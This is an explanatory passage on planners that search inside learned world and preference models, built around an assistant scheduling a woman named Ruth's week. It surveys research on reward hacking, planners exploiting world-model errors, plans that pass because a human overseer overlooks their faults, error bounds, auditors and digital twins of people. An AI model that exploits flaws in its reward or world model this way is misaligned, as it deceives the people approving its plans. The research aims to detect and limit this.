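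A prediction can also match a policy's reward without matching its behaviour. Hamidieh and colleagues built predictions from policies trained on fixed pairs of responses. These predictions recovered most of the reward, but only 13 of 32 were closer to the trained policy than the starting policy was. Developers who use such a prediction to preview what a policy would do could therefore be looking at a different policy with a similar score.

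Hamidieh and colleagues haven't tested whether PoEM predicts unintended effects. They warn that training may exploit rare outputs that the samples don't include, in which case the prediction can fail despite a good coverage score. For now, PoEM is better suited to discarding unpromising rewards with little compute than to approving one. PoEM is unnecessary for a planner like Ruth's, because a trial search shows the actual plan.

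If a person scores the sample outputs for PoEM, random mistakes make the weights less precise and reduce the coverage score. If half the variation in her scores is noise, coverage can't be expected to exceed about 0.5, even with ideal existing policies. If her scores are consistently biased, the weights will be too, and the preview will show the policy those scores would produce.

A person who inspects a finished plan can make a more serious mistake, because her approval may be the last check before the assistant acts. The search picks plans that score highly under a model of her judgements, so it may favour faults that she tends to overlook. If the calendar view doesn't show travel time, for example, both Ruth and the model trained on her choices may like a week in which she crosses town six times a day. She would then approve five such plans in a row, and asking her again would give the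 same result. If she instead overlooked the fault in one plan out of five, independently each time, she would miss it in all five only about once in 3,000 times. The assistant's developers could show her more detail, or ask her sister to look for problems, since a second judge may notice different things.

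## What happens when a planner searches inside an imperfect world model?

The preference model scores predicted weeks, and anyone who approves one of Ruth's weeks in advance is also judging a prediction. Suppose the developers test the two models separately and find that the world model predicts 98% of appointments correctly and the preference model ranks real weeks as Ruth would. The planner then considers a Thursday with the dentist and the school pick-up both at four. The world model predicts each appointment without checking it against the others, so in the predicted week Ruth attends both. The preference model has never scored a week in which she is in two places at once. It adds up the points for both appointments and gives the impossible week the highest score.

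*Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) gives an example from Shooter, a simple video game in which a spaceship at the bottom of the screen fires bullets at three targets. Each shot subtracts 1 point, a hit in the middle of a target adds 20, and any other hit adds 10. The world model predicts each pixel of the next frame from the 7 × 5 block of pixels around it in the current frame. For some pixels of the target, this block is too small to include the bullet underneath, so the model predicts an explosion with the wrong shape.

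The misshapen explosion never appears in the real game, so recordings of the game cannot show what reward it should get. A reward function could give that picture any value and still be right about every picture the game can produce. For planning, the best value is 20, because the bullet has hit the middle of the target. But that value is only right for this world model, since another faulty model might predict the same picture after a miss.

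### Training the reward model on predicted states

Talvitie's remedy is to run the game and the world model side by side with the same actions. Each training example combines the state z that the world model predicts with the reward that the game really paid at that step. The reward model R̂ learns to predict the real reward from the predicted state. If s is the real state at the same step, the quantity to minimise over a plan is

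E|R(s₁, a₁) − R̂(z₁, a₁)| + γE|R(s₂, a₂) − R̂(z₂, a₂)| + γ²E|R(s₃, a₃) − R̂(z₃, a₃)| + …

Talvitie calls this the hallucinated reward error and proves that the average error in the planner's value estimates can't exceed it. The proof assumes that the game has no randomness and that the planner evaluates each action by following it with actions chosen without looking at the state, such as random ones.

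Suppose the ship fires and the bullet hits the middle of a target two steps later. The real rewards are −1, 0 and 20, so with γ = 0.9 the shot is worth 15.2. The explosion is misshapen in the predicted pictures, so a reward function that recognises only correctly shaped explosions gives −1, 0 and 0. The error is 0.81 × 20 = 16.2, and the planner calculates that shooting would only lose a point. A reward model trained on the predicted pictures gives 20 for the misshapen explosion, so its error is 0 even though the picture is still wrong.

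The experiments matched this. With the 7 × 5 block, the planner failed when it used a reward function written from the rules of the game, even after Talvitie trained the world model to recover from its own mistakes. With that world model, the planner also did poorly using a reward model trained on real pictures, but it did about as well as a planner with a perfect world model when the reward model was trained on predicted pictures.

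Ruth's developers could try something similar by training the preference model on predicted weeks, each labelled with her rating of the week that actually followed. The double-booked Thursday would then get a low score, because she missed an appointment. But the developers would have to carry out some bad plans to get these labels, and collect new ones whenever they changed the world model. The preference model would also become a less accurate description of Ruth's preferences, since its scores would partly correct for the world model's mistakes. And a planner that searches hard for the best sequence of actions will probably reach stranger states than the random sequences in Talvitie's proof do.

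### Reward hacking and model exploitation

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adapts it to world models. Both definitions concern a pair of policies, π and π′, whose ranking under the learned model is the reverse of their true ranking. In the table, R and T are the true reward function and environment, R̂ and T̂ are the learned versions, and J is the average return.

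| | Reward hacking | Model exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| What may be wrong | The reward function | The world model |
| What stays the same | The environment | The reward function |
| In truth, π is better | J_R(π) > J_R(π′) | J_T(π) > J_T(π′) |
| By the learned model, π′ is better | J_R̂(π′) > J_R̂(π) | J_T̂(π′) > J_T̂(π) |
| Example | Splitting the tax return into forty items | Errands across town ten minutes apart |

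If an error in the world model can make a planner wrongly prefer policy π′ to policy π, an error in the reward function can too. The faulty reward function would reward whatever π′ does more often than π in the real environment, and penalise whatever it does less often. So developers can't tell which model to repair just from knowing that the planner ranked two policies the wrong way round. The converse doesn't hold, because if the reward depends only on the action and the policies ignore the state, only an error in the reward function can change their ranking.

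### Why some reversal is unavoidable

Suppose the planner may use any policy, including any randomised one. Skalse and colleagues proved that a learned reward function then avoids every reversal only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward function does or gives them all the same value. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves the same for world models. The result still holds if the planner may use only policies close to the best one, or only nearly deterministic ones.

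The idea of the proof is easiest to see with two choices. The assistant books a dinner on Tuesday with probability p and a swim on Friday with probability q. The true value to Ruth is 2p + q. The world model underestimates the traffic on the way back from the pool, so the planner calculates 2p + 1.1q. If p and q both start at 0.5, raising p by 0.0525 and lowering q by 0.1 increases the true value by 0.005 but decreases the calculated value by 0.005.

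The gradient at any policy gives the direction of change in the probabilities that raises the value fastest. Here the gradients are (2, 1) for the true value and (2, 1.1) for the calculated one. Whenever two gradients point in different directions, as these do, some small change raises one value and lowers the other. If the gradients instead point in the same direction at every policy in some region, the two models must rank all policies identically, because each value is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's probabilities, and the behaviour of such a function in a small region determines it everywhere.

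Skalse and colleagues were able to use a simpler argument because a policy's return is a weighted sum of the rewards. The world model's probabilities multiply together over successive steps, so the return isn't a weighted sum of them.

### Planners with a short list of options

The proof relies on small changes to a policy, so it doesn't apply when the planner chooses from a finite list. In that case, Skalse and colleagues showed that for any true reward function there is another that ranks the policies differently and still distinguishes some of them, but never reverses the order of any two. To find it, you gradually change the true reward function into its negative, which would reverse every ranking, and stop as soon as any two policies tie. For example, if three weeks are worth 2, 1 and 0, scoring them 2, 0 and 0 makes the last two tie without reversing any ranking.

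*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from the original theorem: the policies' visit counts must not all lie on a single line. A policy's visit counts measure how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. If the counts do all lie on a single line, every pair of policies ties at the same moment and the method finds nothing useful.

The method has no counterpart for world models because probabilities can't be negative, so a world model has no opposite to change into. The paper gives an example with two states and three policies. One policy earns the reward at every step, another never earns it, and the third earns it in only one of the states. Every possible world model ranks these policies in the same order.

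The paper describes this as exploitation persisting in finite sets, but the example doesn't support a claim that strong. If every world model ranks these three policies the same way, a faulty world model can't make a planner choose the wrong one. The example only rules out a general guarantee like the one for reward functions, and the paper leaves open when a weaker guarantee might hold.

### How far ahead can a planner safely look?

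To measure how large a reversal can be, researchers use the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let ε_R be the largest error in any reward, and let δ be the largest share of probability that the world model puts on the wrong next states, for any state and action. For every policy, the difference between the predicted and real returns is at most

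ε_R / (1 − γ) + γδ / (1 − γ)²

The second term has a square because the world model can make an error at every step, and each error can affect all later rewards. With perfect rewards, δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 99, which is almost useless because no return can exceed 100.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found that the usual proof counts some errors more than once. If the world model misplaces 1% of the probability at each step, at least 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, is still in the right place after 100 steps. The old proof adds 1% for every step and reaches 100%. They replace the limit with

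1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − δ))

This bound gives 49.7 in the same case. No tighter bound is possible without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr describe an example that reaches it exactly. In their example, the real system stays forever in a state with a reward of 1 per step, but the world model predicts a 1% chance at each step of moving permanently to a state with no reward. If a planner optimises the faulty model, its regret is at most twice the bound, since the model's estimate may be too low for the best policy and too high for the one the planner chooses.

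The limit assumes the worst case for misplaced probability, so it can cover impossible states like the double-booked Thursday. But it applies only if every reward is between 0 and 1, so the developers would first have to restrict the preference model's scores to that range.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses the improved limit to define a safe horizon. It calls a world model ε-exploitable if, for some pair of policies, one is better by more than ε in reality and the other is better by more than ε according to the model. The effective horizon of a planner is 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that matter to it. No reversal of this size is possible if the effective horizon is at most

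H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

With a tolerance of ε = 1 and a model error of δ = 0.01, H = (2 + √400) / 2 = 11 steps. To extend this to 101 steps, the developers would have to reduce the model error to 0.0001. So looking about ten times as far ahead requires a model about a hundred times as accurate.

If each step of Ruth's plan is a day, 11 steps are enough for a week, and a tolerance of 1 is the difference between the best possible day and the worst. But the developers would have to know that the world model misplaces no more than 1% of the probability for any day and any action. A test on held-out data gives only the average error over the days it includes. This measure of misplaced probability also counts errors that make no difference to Ruth.

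### How much do the theorems imply?

Under the strict definitions, any reversal counts, however small. In the example with the dinner and the swim, the largest reversal is worth 0.05 out of a possible 3, and it doesn't change the planner's choice, because booking both is best under either formula. If every available policy is in reality within 0.01 of the best, choosing the wrong one loses at most 0.01, so the result about policies close to the best one is less alarming than it sounds.

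The safe horizon takes size into account, but it covers the worst case. The paper compares its limit with the actual reversals in a small example with three states, where γ = 0.9 and no return can exceed 10:

| Model error δ | Largest actual reversal | Largest the theorem allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0 | 5.58 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 7.83 |
| 0.64 | 4.35 | 8.52 |
| 0.81 | 0.66 | 8.79 |

The model with an error of 0.81 caused a much smaller reversal than the one with 0.64, so the size of the error was a poor guide to the harm. The model with an error of 0.40 reversed nothing because it gave every policy the same value, which makes it useless for planning. The paper acknowledges that small, rare reversals are unlikely to raise safety concerns in practice.

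*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking closer to what developers worry about. It starts with a base policy, such as typical human driving, and a reward function that correlates with the true one on the base policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs if optimising this reward function yields less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than the one from Skalse and colleagues.

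By this definition, an assistant that overrates the swim isn't reward hacking, because booking both events is worth 3, compared with 1.5 for booking each half the time. The preference model that overrated the sleepless week still fails, because optimising it reduces the average value from 0.80 to 0, even though its scores have a correlation of 0.99 with the true values on the usual mix of weeks. The looser definition can miss large losses, though, since a planner that achieved a value of 1.6 when 3 was available would pass.

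So the theorems show that every faulty world model reverses some ranking, but they don't show that a planner will find a harmful reversal. A search favours overrated plans, but how often this causes harm is an empirical question.

### What happens in practice

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) examines MuZero, a planner that plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level. MuZero's world model predicts only what the planner needs: future rewards, the value of each situation and the moves that are likely to be good. It doesn't predict the next picture or board position.

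He et al. trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a spacecraft and 20 to play the video game Breakout, then compared each agent's predicted rewards with the real ones. For the policy that had collected the training data, the predictions were almost exact over a step or two, but the errors grew as the agents predicted further ahead, up to ten steps. The researchers also examined every sequence of four actions, or eight for the cart. The less likely an agent was to take a sequence, the worse its world model predicted the result. In the cart and landing tasks, world models from early in training also made large errors about the better policies their agents learned later. A planner with such a model may fail to recognise a good new policy.

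MuZero normally concentrates its search on moves that a policy network, trained on earlier searches, rates highly. The researchers also tested the search without this guidance, giving all moves equal weight and estimating values with random play inside the world model. The search then worked to some extent on the cart but failed completely in the other two tasks. When they restored the policy network's guidance, planning improved on the network's own choices for the cart and the spacecraft, though by much less than planning with the true rules of the game. In Breakout, it did no better than the network alone.

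He and colleagues conclude that the suggestions save time and also keep the search where the world model is accurate, much as regularisation keeps Ruth's assistant close to her usual weeks. The study covers one algorithm and three tasks without randomness, so other world models may generalise better. But it shows that a planner can do well with a world model that would fail under a wider search.

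Planners don't always exploit errors in their models. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found small differences between predicted and actual returns on a task in which a jointed pendulum has to swing upright, using three training runs and ten test episodes for each. The paper suggests this is probably because the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. This is one task, and the paper notes that its models may be less accurate elsewhere, but the theorems also support using a short horizon.

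### Training an auditor on past mistakes

If developers can carry out some plans and compare the results with the predictions, they can train another model to recognise scores that are too high. *Trusting Imagined Futures* (Kong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots that act on camera images and written instructions. The robots learn by imitating recorded movements that the method selects.

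Each starting position has one recorded sequence of movements and four alternatives. A world model generates a video predicting the outcome of each sequence, and a reward model scores the video. To train the reward model and the auditor, the researchers collected 32,000 generated videos and paired each with the result of carrying out the same movements in a simulator. They rated the quality of each result using their own formula, based on progress, correctness of the goal, handling of the object, safety and smoothness.

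The auditor is a small network that takes as input the reward model's outputs, its uncertainty and basic measurements of the video, such as sharpness. It learned to detect cases where the predicted quality was at least 0.58, the real quality was at most 0.42, and the gap was at least 0.20. The system uses the candidate with the highest predicted score only if its lead over the existing recording is more than 0.15 and the auditor's risk score is at most 0.50. Otherwise it keeps the existing recording.

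To see how much the imagined videos cost in accuracy, Kong and colleagues trained separate reward models with different inputs and tested them on 384 starting positions, without the auditor:

| What the reward model sees | Picks the best candidate | Average real quality of its pick |
|---|---|---|
| First image, instruction and movements | 29.95% | 0.4527 |
| The same and an imagined video | 33.07% | 0.4603 |
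| The same and a recorded video | 50.52% | 0.4735 |

Always keeping the existing recording gives an average quality of 0.4444, and always picking the best candidate would give 0.4871. Choosing based on imagined videos falls 0.0268 short of the best. About half of this loss, 0.0132, disappears when the reward model scores recorded videos instead of imagined ones, so roughly that much comes from the world model. The other half remains, so improving only one of the two models would leave much of the loss in place. The sequences had at most eight commands at 20 per second, so the world model had to predict less than half a second.

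With imagined videos, the reward model scored an alternative higher than the existing recording in 310 of the 384 cases, but 219 of these alternatives were actually worse. The average quality still rose, because the good replacements gained more than the bad ones lost. With the required lead and the auditor, the system made only 111 replacements, of which 59 were worse. The average quality was almost the same, at 0.4602.

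The auditor's risk scores were moderately good at identifying badly overrated candidates. Given one badly overrated candidate and one that wasn't, it assigned the higher risk to the overrated one 77% of the time. Only 23 of the 310 preferred alternatives were badly overrated by the auditor's definition. Of those 23, 14 were in the fifth of candidates with the highest risk scores, and one was in the fifth with the lowest.

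The researchers then trained robot policies on the selected recordings and measured how often they completed 40 simulated tasks:

| Training recordings | Task success |
|---|---|
| Existing recordings only | 73.25% |
| Highest predicted score | 74.23% |
| Highest score with a lead above 0.15 | 74.78% |
| The same with the auditor | 76.25% |

The auditor added 1.47 percentage points and helped in all three training runs. Compared with using the existing recordings, success rose by 5.73 points on the group of long tasks but fell by 1.00 point on another group. Logistic regression, a simpler risk estimate, reached 75.65% with the same number of replacements, so only part of the improvement depended on the particular auditor.

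Kong and colleagues also tried the method on a real robot arm. Of 60 selected movements, the number completed without a collision or other fault rose from 35 to 42. This test used recorded videos, so it shows that the auditor can catch errors in the reward model, but not whether it catches errors in imagined videos outside the simulator. They say further work must establish how much new feedback an auditor needs when the models or the candidates change.

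Ruth's developers could collect similar evidence every Friday by scoring both the week the assistant predicted and the week she actually had. A gap between these scores comes from the world model, and the developers can measure it without knowing what Ruth values. A gap between the score for her actual week and her own rating suggests an error in the preference model, if they trust the rating. But she would provide only about fifty pairs a year, so an auditor would have to learn mostly from other people's weeks.

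### Asking people what could really happen

People can also help repair the world model itself. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, propose asking them which of two imagined plans is more realistic, because asking which is better can make exploitation worse. In their example, one route through a maze reaches the goal in seven steps, while another takes three because it goes through a wall. Someone who judges by success may prefer the shorter route, and a reward model trained on that answer will encourage the planner to exploit the world model's error.

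RENEW then uses the answers to train the world model instead of the reward model. It applies the Bradley-Terry formula, using the world model's log probability for each sequence as the score. Training therefore lowers the probability of sequences that people call unrealistic. To reduce the number of questions people must answer, RENEW starts its imagined sequences in states where several copies of the world model disagree.

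With 1,600 answers, the share of correctly predicted moves in a 10 × 10 maze rose from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the starting states were random. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game, training from random starting states made the world model worse, while RENEW improved it. Learning a world model from comparisons alone is far less efficient. It took about a million answers to match or beat the results from 1,000 recorded moves. All the answers came from a program that knew the correct moves, so the results don't show how well people would do. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured errors and uncertainty in the world model but did not measure whether a planner stopped exploiting it.

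The distinction between a good plan and a realistic one also matters when Ruth previews her week. If the developers ask only whether she likes the plan, she may approve a Thursday on which she crosses town in ten minutes, because she would enjoy such a day. They should also ask whether she could do it. She knows the traffic on the route, and her answer doesn't depend on what she values.

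## Does a preference model stay reliable when it is run forward in time?

When Ruth's assistant plans a week, it can assume that her tastes will stay much the same from Sunday to Saturday. To decide whether to sign her up for a two-year gym contract, it has to predict what she will want long after anyone last asked her. The preference model then works like a second world model, predicting next week's preferences from this week's and using that prediction to predict the week after.

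People call such a model "stable" when they mean at least three different things:

- *Repeatability*: the same question gets the same answer if nothing relevant has changed.
- *Convergence*: after a disturbance, such as an illness or a wonderful holiday, preferences return to where they would otherwise have been.
- *Bounded error*: the gap between predicted and real preferences stays below some limit, however far ahead the model predicts.

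Both a person's preferences and a model's can be repeatable and converge. Planning requires the model's error to stay bounded, which depends on how well the model matches the person. A model that always returned the scores it learned in January would be perfectly repeatable, but its error would grow if Ruth's preferences changed.

### A small error, repeated

Let x(t) be how much more than usual Ruth wants to go out in week t, so that x is 0 when she feels as she usually does. The simplest model of how this changes is

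x(t+1) = a x(t) + u

where a is the share of this week's enthusiasm that carries over to the next, and u is a push from outside, such as a new friend who keeps inviting her.

Suppose a good party raises her enthusiasm, x, to 1 and there is no further push. The true value of a is 0.98, so her enthusiasm slowly fades, but the developers estimated it at 1.02, so the model predicts that her enthusiasm will slowly build. In another case, x starts at 0 and the new friend adds 0.1 every week.

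| | After 1 week | After 10 weeks | After 100 weeks | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.98, no push | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0 |
| a = 1.02, no push | 1.02 | 1.22 | 7.2 | Grows without limit |
| a = 0.95, push of 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.99 | 2 |
| a = 0.99, push of 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 6.34 | 10 |

In the first case, the prediction is off by only 0.04 after a week, which the noise in Ruth's answers would easily hide. After 100 weeks, the assistant is planning parties for someone who is almost back to normal. In the second case, the system is stable for both values of a, and it settles when the amount that fades each week equals the push, so (1 − a)x = 0.1. A model that used a = 0.95 when the true value was 0.99 would eventually be wrong by a factor of five, but a ten-week trial would barely distinguish the two values.

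If the assistant asks Ruth every Sunday how she feels and restarts its predictions from her answer, errors don't build up from one week to the next. Accumulated error therefore matters mainly for commitments that last longer than the time between questions.

The error in a plan's predicted value doesn't have to grow like this. The simulation lemma limits it if the model gives nearly the right probabilities to the next states. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, points out that developers commonly train models to minimise the distance between the predicted and actual next state instead. A small distance ensures a small error in value if the model's values are smooth, meaning that nearby states have similar values. Suppose each week's reward is x, the discount factor is 0.99, and any change in x is multiplied by a each week.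 If a = 0.98, changing x by 0.01 today changes the return by 0.34. If a = 1.02, the change in x grows faster than the discounting shrinks it, so its effect on the return has no limit.

### Contraction and Lyapunov functions

A system contracts if the distance between any two states shrinks by at least a fixed factor at every step. If there were two copies of Ruth and only one had just been to the party, then with a = 0.95 the difference between their preferences would shrink by 5% a week, so their preferences would converge.

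Contraction also limits how far errors can build up. If the model contracts by a factor a and each one-week prediction is wrong by at most e, old errors shrink while new ones arrive, so the total is at most

e + ae + a²e + … = e / (1 − a)

With a = 0.95, this bound is 20e. But e has to cover the states that Ruth will reach. If the true value of a is 0.99 and the model uses 0.95, the weekly error is 0.04x. Developers who tested the model while x was below 1 would put e at 0.04 and expect a total error of at most 0.8. As x approaches 10, the weekly error approaches 0.4 and the total approaches 8, which is the difference between the true settling point of 10 and the model's prediction of 2. This is the familiar problem of coverage, except that the untested states are ones Ruth has not yet reached.

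Stability in a system with many variables is often easier to prove with a Lyapunov function, which gives every state a number V. V is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and falls along every path the system can take. It is like the height of a marble in a bowl. If the marble always loses height until it reaches the bottom, you know where it will end up without tracing its route. In Ruth's case, V = x² is a Lyapunov function when a is 0.98, because it falls by about 4% a week, but not when a is 1.02, because it then rises by about 4% a week.

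### Building stability into a learned model

Finding a Lyapunov function for a neural network that somebody has already trained is hard. Manek and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models*, avoid this by training two networks together. One proposes a rate of change f̂(x) for each state. The other calculates V, and its design guarantees a bowl shape with a single lowest point at zero. If the proposed change would not lower V fast enough, the model subtracts just enough of the uphill part:

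f(x) = f̂(x) − ∇V(x) × max(0, ∇V(x)·f̂(x) + αV(x)) / ‖∇V(x)‖²

∇V(x) points in the direction in which V rises fastest, and α is the rate at which V has to fall.

Suppose V = x² and α = 0.04, and the first network predicts that Ruth's enthusiasm grows by 2% a week, so f̂ = 0.02x. The slope ∇V is 2x, so the term inside the maximum is 0.04x² + 0.04x² = 0.08x². Multiplying by 2x and dividing by 4x² gives a correction of 0.04x. Subtracting this from f̂ gives f = −0.02x, so the final model predicts that her enthusiasm fades by 2% a week.

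Manek and Kolter prove that every model of this form returns to its resting point exponentially fast. They tested the method on a simulated eight-link pendulum. Over about 1,000 steps, an ordinary network's error kept growing, while the stable model's error rose and then fell. The experiments covered systems without a controller. *Data-Driven Control with Inherent Lyapunov Stability* (2023) extends the idea by learning the model, the controller and the Lyapunov function together.

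### Why imposed stability can be false

A pendulum with friction does come to rest, so the constraint gave the network true information. We don't know whether the constraint is true of Ruth. In the calculation above, the correction produced the right answer only because α happened to match how fast her enthusiasm fades. With α = 0.2, the same network would have predicted a fall of 10% a week. The theorem also holds for untrained networks with random weights, so a model's stability is not evidence that it describes anyone's preferences.

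A person may also truly change course. Suppose Ruth joins a choir, loves it, and no longer wants to go out to dinner on rehearsal nights. A model that has her old routine as its resting point will treat the choir as a disturbance and predict that she will lose interest. An assistant that relied on it might decline the second season on her behalf. (Whether it should serve the wishes she had before or after she joined is a separate question.)

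The developers could notice this kind of mistake because the errors would all be in the same direction. Every month, Ruth would want the choir more than the model had predicted. If errors were independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance of eight in a row on the same side would be 1 in 128. The developers could then let the resting point move, but they would have to predict where it moves, and the theorem doesn't help with that.

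### How repeatable are people's answers?

Developers need to know how consistent people are before they can judge a model of them. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had 1,052 Americans answer 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of attitudes and behaviour, twice, two weeks apart. On average, participants gave the same answer 81% of the time. In the dataset *Twin-2K-500* (2025), consistency was 82% across 17 tasks, but this measure gives partial credit for close answers.

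These percentages make people look more consistent than they are, because many questions have an answer that most people give. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) therefore subtract the average answer to each question from each person's answer. If people on average give a dinner with friends 7 out of 10 and Ruth gives it 9, her deviation is 2. Using the repeated questions in *Twin-2K-500*, typically asked about four weeks apart, they found that 61% of the variance in deviations was the same on both occasions. They treat the other 39%, which changed, as noise.

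Most of the lasting part was specific to the question. Only 6 of the 61 percentage points came from some people giving higher answers than others in general. So knowing that Ruth is enthusiastic helps the developers very little, and they need to find out what she thinks about dinners, choirs and gyms separately.

A retest after a few weeks can't show how fast preferences drift. Suppose the lasting part of each answer follows the equation for x(t) above, with random pushes and a step of one month. A correlation of 0.61 between answers a month apart is then consistent with a five-year correlation of 0.61 if a is 1, 0.34 if a is 0.99, or 0.19 if a is 0.98.

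### Do models of people match this consistency?

A digital twin is a language model given a record of one person and asked to answer as that person would. In the original 2024 experiment, Park and colleagues gave a language model the transcript of a two-hour interview with each participant. The model's survey answers matched the participant's 69% of the time. Participants matched their own earlier answers 81% of the time, and dividing the first rate by the second gives the study's best-known figure, 85%. But a model given only each person's age, gender, race and politics reached 71% on the same scale.

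In a later revision with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, Park and colleagues added survey answers to the interviews. The simulations then matched people 73% of the time, compared with 61% using demographic facts alone and 80% for people retaking the test themselves. The interviews and survey answers therefore closed about 12 of the 19 points between the demographic simulations and people's own consistency. They didn't help with economic games, in which participants divided real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29, slightly worse than the 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everyone. People's own choices two weeks later differed by 0.21.

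*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested digital twins on 164 outcomes in 19 new studies. Accuracy in the table is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale. The correlation is across people for each outcome, so it measures whether the twins' answers reflect differences between people.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
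|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| No personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Giving a language-model twin hundreds of a person's answers improved its accuracy by only 0.014 over a model that knew nothing about the person. Ahn and colleagues found that the twins missed mostly lasting differences between people rather than noise. A person's own earlier answer to a question recovered 58% of the lasting, question-specific part, while the language model, which didn't see that answer, recovered about 10%. Fine-tuning on human answers made the spread of predictions more realistic in one dataset, but it made the models worse at recovering the lasting, question-specific part in both datasets where they could test it.

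These results conflict less than they appear to, because twins seem to do best when the record contains something close to the question. According to Park and colleagues, the interviews stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave a basis for inferring about four in ten. Ahn and colleagues found that the twins did much better on questions about support for policies than on the other tasks. Asking Ruth about the gym would probably help her assistant more than a long description of her personality.

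Developers can easily make a simulated person's answers more repeatable, but this may not make them more accurate. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) reports that simulated people follow their party too closely, and that the usual remedies work by making their answers more random. With one language model, these remedies reduced reliability to 33–59% of the human level, so a simulated panel asked twice would change its opinions about twice as much as real people did over ten days.

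One way to restore consistency is to sharpen the probabilities, making likely answers likelier. At the setting Bang and colleagues chose for their own method, a simulated person who says yes 60% of the time would say yes 94% of the time. The chance of getting the same answer twice would rise from 52% to 88%, without any new information about anyone. When they sharpened the probabilities for existing kinds of simulated people, members of each party converged on its most common pattern of answers, and the correlations between opinions became less realistic. Their own method did better by giving each simulated person lasting traits. But it draws these traits at random, so it can produce a more realistic population without describing any particular person.

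### Predictions over years

None of the retests above lasted more than a few weeks. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a review of attempts to copy personalities, describes the work of Park and colleagues as "not longitudinal".

Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, used a Dutch panel survey that has followed the same households for many years. They built digital twins of its members from answers given before 2023 and compared the twins' predictions with the same people's later answers. On the panel's regular questionnaires, the twins predicted the exact answer up to 54% of the time, compared with 48% for a model with no personal information. The earlier answers came from different questionnaires, so we can't tell how much of the error was due to the passage of time and how much to the change of subject.

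Old records can also become misleading. In *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026), simulated people based on privacy behaviour in 2014 scored 0.676 at reproducing the distribution of answers in a 2023 survey, while the baseline scored 0.780. Those based on a 2019 survey still performed well. The paper attributes the decline to changes in technology and data sharing, and suggests that attitudes to privacy may last longer than habits.

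Telling a model the date and what has happened since its data were collected may not be enough to keep its predictions up to date. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) tested digital twins, which are models of individual people, against the answers those people gave repeatedly during the COVID-19 pandemic. Changing the date, or adding information about the pandemic and other events, barely affected accuracy, which stayed between 0.784 and 0.788 for the most accurate model. This may be because people's answers didn't change much either. But a twin that gives the same answers whatever the date can't be used to predict a change in preferences.

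*Beyond Static Snapshots* (Pi and Qian, 2026) predicts how the values of demographic groups change between waves of the World Values Survey, and including social events improved the predictions by up to 34%. A planner for one person can't rely on group forecasts. If half of Ruth's friends start to enjoy going out and the other half stop, the group's average stays the same, but a forecast of "no change" is wrong for every friend.

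*Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest test with individuals. The test uses Americans' Changing Lives, a survey of the same people in 1986, 1989, 1994, 2001, 2011 and 2019. Language models had to predict each person's 2019 answers from the earlier ones. Larger models did better, but size helped less than it did on most of the study's other tasks.

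The same study also used Psych-101, the collection of psychology experiments on which Binz and others trained Centaur, a language model that predicts people's choices. In this test, a model predicts each choice from the choices the person actually made and the rewards they received up to that point. The model's own mistakes never become part of that history, so a good score shows only that it can predict one choice ahead.

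Bowers and others object to using language models in this way because the models often violate the cognitive limits on human behaviour. For choices like those in the tests, it is reasonable to reply that a planner needs only correct predictions, not a correct account of how people think. But a planner may go beyond those choices, and the accuracy of the predictions then depends on whether the model has learned the right process. Ziems and colleagues found that larger models were no better at reproducing some human tendencies, including risk aversion. Fine-tuning didn't change this for models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

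### Drift in simulated conversations

Long conversations are a quicker way to see how simulated opinions change. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) had groups of six simulated Korean citizens discuss a question of public policy. Over three rounds, 35–50% of the citizens changed sides. Persuasion doesn't seem to explain this for five of the six language models tested, because the groups' final positions were nearly the same when each citizen could see only its own earlier contributions.

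On six of seven questions, the rooms ended with similar opinions whether everyone started on one side, everyone started on the other, or the room was evenly split. But on five of the seven, the real population's opinion fell outside the range of the rooms' final opinions. A planner that used such a simulation to predict Ruth's future opinions would get a consistent answer that reflected the language model more than her.

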